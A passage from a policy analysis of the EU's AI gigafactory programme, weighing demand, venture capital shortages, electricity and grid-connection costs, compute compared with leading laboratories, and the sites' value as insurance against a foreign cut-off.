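The sceptics' third objection is that demand may be too low. CEPS asks in the subtitle of *EU plans for AI (giga)factories* (2025) whether the sites will be "cathedrals in the desert". At €1.50 per chip per hour, the committed public money would pay for about 30,000 of the 220,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1. The consortia would have to rent out the other 190,000, which would bring in about €2.5 billion a year if fully booked. That is about a sixth of the venture capital that European AI companies raised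 in 2025. Start-ups alone could not meet that target, but it is not impossible, because large manufacturers, banks and cloud companies can also rent chips.

### Aghion's view that research and capital matter more

Philippe Aghion, a French economist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for his work on innovation and growth, told DW that Europe needs a better research environment with long-term funding, more venture capital and more pension funds. He also wants France and Germany to set up a military research agency like DARPA, the American agency that helped create the internet. He thinks catching up in large language models might be hard or even impossible, but that Europe could lead in specialised AI, for example in health, where it has excellent data.

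Thomas Saueressig, a board member at SAP, wants to use AI to strengthen Europe's existing industries. Marlene Schörner of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin points to differences between member states' bankruptcy laws, which make investors unsure what they can recover if a company fails. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that if he had to name one obstacle for AI start-ups, it would be finance.

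Batista Cabanas and Heinz give figures to support him:

- American AI companies attract $60–70 billion in venture capital a year, against $7–8 billion in the EU. With Warso's newer figure for Europe, the ratio is closer to four to one than nine to one.
- Only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a border, so a founder in Lisbon has far less within reach than one in Paris.
- European AI companies take 30% longer than American ones to close a sale to a business, and the deals are half the size.
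- Europe has about 30% more AI specialists per head than the United States, but three-quarters of the Europeans who earn an AI doctorate at an American university stay for at least five years.

A gigafactory could lower a start-up's computing bill, but it would do little to help the company hire people or sell its product in 27 national markets.

### Whether computing power is the main shortage

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American laboratories, own very little of the hardware they use. They became large users of computing power because investors and customers gave them the money to rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A European developer with the same money could do the same, in Europe or elsewhere, unless it insisted on a European operator. This supports Aghion's view that capital comes first.

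Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, fits the same pattern. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted a much larger European programme, but the company did not wait for one. In June 2025 it announced its own AI cloud in France, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By EuroHPC's score for the B200, that is about 58,000 H100-equivalents, more than a large gigafactory needs to open. Mistral can get chips if it can pay for them. OpenAI's advantage is that it can spend $50 billion on computing in one year, and a gigafactory would not give Mistral that ability.

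Use of the existing AI factories should be the best evidence of unmet demand. The Commission has quickly expanded the network to 19 factories and 13 "antennas" that widen regional access, as The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported. But figures on how full the machines are, and how many hours go to companies rather than universities, are hard to find. Start-ups and smaller companies can also use the AI factories free of charge, so a long queue would not show that they were willing to pay. Because a gigafactory has to sell most of its hours, a more useful figure would be how many users went on to rent chips commercially after their free hours ran out.

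In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, found that the EU had had little success in developing an AI ecosystem, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. The auditors criticised outdated and vague investment targets and weak coordination and monitoring. Their report predates the gigafactory plan and does not assess it, but the criticism still applies to a programme with a €20 billion target for private investment and no published figures for demand.

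On the evidence available, a lack of computing power is a problem for European researchers and for companies that need a European operator to run their computing. For most AI start-ups, a lack of money and customers seems to be a bigger obstacle. A developer with little computing power also finds it harder to build a product that attracts investors. That is an argument for increasing both computing power and funding, but more chips would not make up for missing capital.

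### Electricity prices and grid connections

In its June report, the Commission wrote that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. This raises the total cost of an AI data centre by a smaller proportion, because the chips are so expensive.

By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Running continuously, it would use 21,900 kilowatt-hours a year. The table assumes a European electricity price of €0.10 per kilowatt-hour and a cost of €100,000 for each chip and the equipment around it, spread over five years.

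| Yearly cost per chip | Europe | Rival paying half as much for power | Rival paying a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Electricity | €2,190 | €1,095 | €730 |
| Total | €22,190 | €21,095 | €20,730 |

The European site costs 5–7% more to run. This would hurt an operator renting out the same chips as its competitors, but it would not ruin a site with enough customers. Unrented chips are a far greater danger, because each one still costs €20,000 a year.

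Grid connection is a bigger threat to the timetable. A site needs transformers to take power from the high-voltage network, and Galileo Research puts the wait for them at more than 160 weeks. A consortium that signed its contract in late June 2027 and ordered a transformer that day would receive it in July 2030, a year and a half after the first phase was due to open. Only groups that already have a connection, or have already ordered the equipment, can keep to the schedule.

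The first phase needs at most about 50 MW per site, which an existing industrial connection may be able to supply. The expansion needs 120 or 150 MW by about the end of 2030. SpaceXAI avoided the wait for grid power in Memphis by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. A European consortium that did the same would probably lose marks for sustainability and might not get a permit.

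Prices and connection times vary from place to place. Start Campus has permission for 1.2 gigawatts in Sines, eight times the minimum for a large gigafactory. High prices and slow connections are therefore better arguments for choosing sites carefully than for abandoning the programme, although placing seven sites in seven countries limits the choice.

### Matching the leading laboratories

Epoch's estimates of how much computing power each laboratory used at the end of 2025 make the answer fairly clear.

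| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

If one European developer rented every chip in all seven gigafactories in 2030, at their full minimum size, it would have about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Four of these five laboratories probably each had more than that in 2025. A developer with a large gigafactory to itself would have about 120,000, slightly more than the 103,000 OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

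A company using a gigafactory could train a useful model, because developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of quality than they did in 2023. It could compete for the lead only if the consortia built many times the minimum capacity or the company found a much more efficient method, and neither can be relied on.

### Serving European industry and science

The gigafactories suit this aim much better. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its own scans, or a manufacturer that runs one on its production data, needs far fewer chips than a laboratory training a leading model. The public share in Phase 1 would be about as large as a second JUPITER, which would considerably help university researchers who now compete for time on AI factories.

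It is less certain that a gigafactory is the best way to provide researchers with computing time. Governments could spend the same €2 billion on computing time at existing European data centres, and researchers would not have to wait until late 2028. At the same price, they would get roughly the same number of hours. The advantage of a gigafactory is the capacity it adds, which depends on whether investors would have built that capacity anyway. The advantage also depends on how much of the commercial part European companies can use, since an American tenant may take most of it.

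Aghion's proposals would make the sites more useful, because a start-up with enough capital can pay for the computing hours it needs and a research group with long-term funding can keep the engineers who know how to use them. The amounts are small compared with the sums for computing. A €1 million grant would pay for 76 H100-equivalents for a year at €1.50 an hour each, or for several engineers.

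### Insurance against a cut-off

European leaders worry that a foreign government could use Europe's dependence on its technology as a weapon, the Associated Press reported. If American companies stopped offering their AI services in Europe, the gigafactories could keep some services running, because the chips would be in Europe and a European-led consortium would operate them.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how many people the gigafactories could serve. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power, or some 870,000 H100-equivalents, to run models for around a billion users. At that rate, the EU's 450 million inhabitants would need about 390,000. The seven sites could serve about 310 million people at their Phase 1 minimum and the whole population at their Phase 2 minimum, with almost half of the Phase 2 capacity left over.

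This is an optimistic estimate. People use AI more heavily than in 2025, and an agent that works on a task for hours needs much more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. The sites would also need a good model they were free to run, and could do no other work at the same time. But the estimate suggests that a programme far too small to match the leading laboratories could still be large enough to supply hospitals, ministries and important companies with AI.

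The insurance would not last indefinitely, because the sites would still depend on American chips and the software that runs them. It would also work only if those users could use the machines. In Phase 1 the public buyers have a contract for perhaps 15% of the hours, and in a crisis every other customer would also want more computing. Governments that see the gigafactories as insurance should therefore ask for emergency priority before they sign the contracts in 2027.
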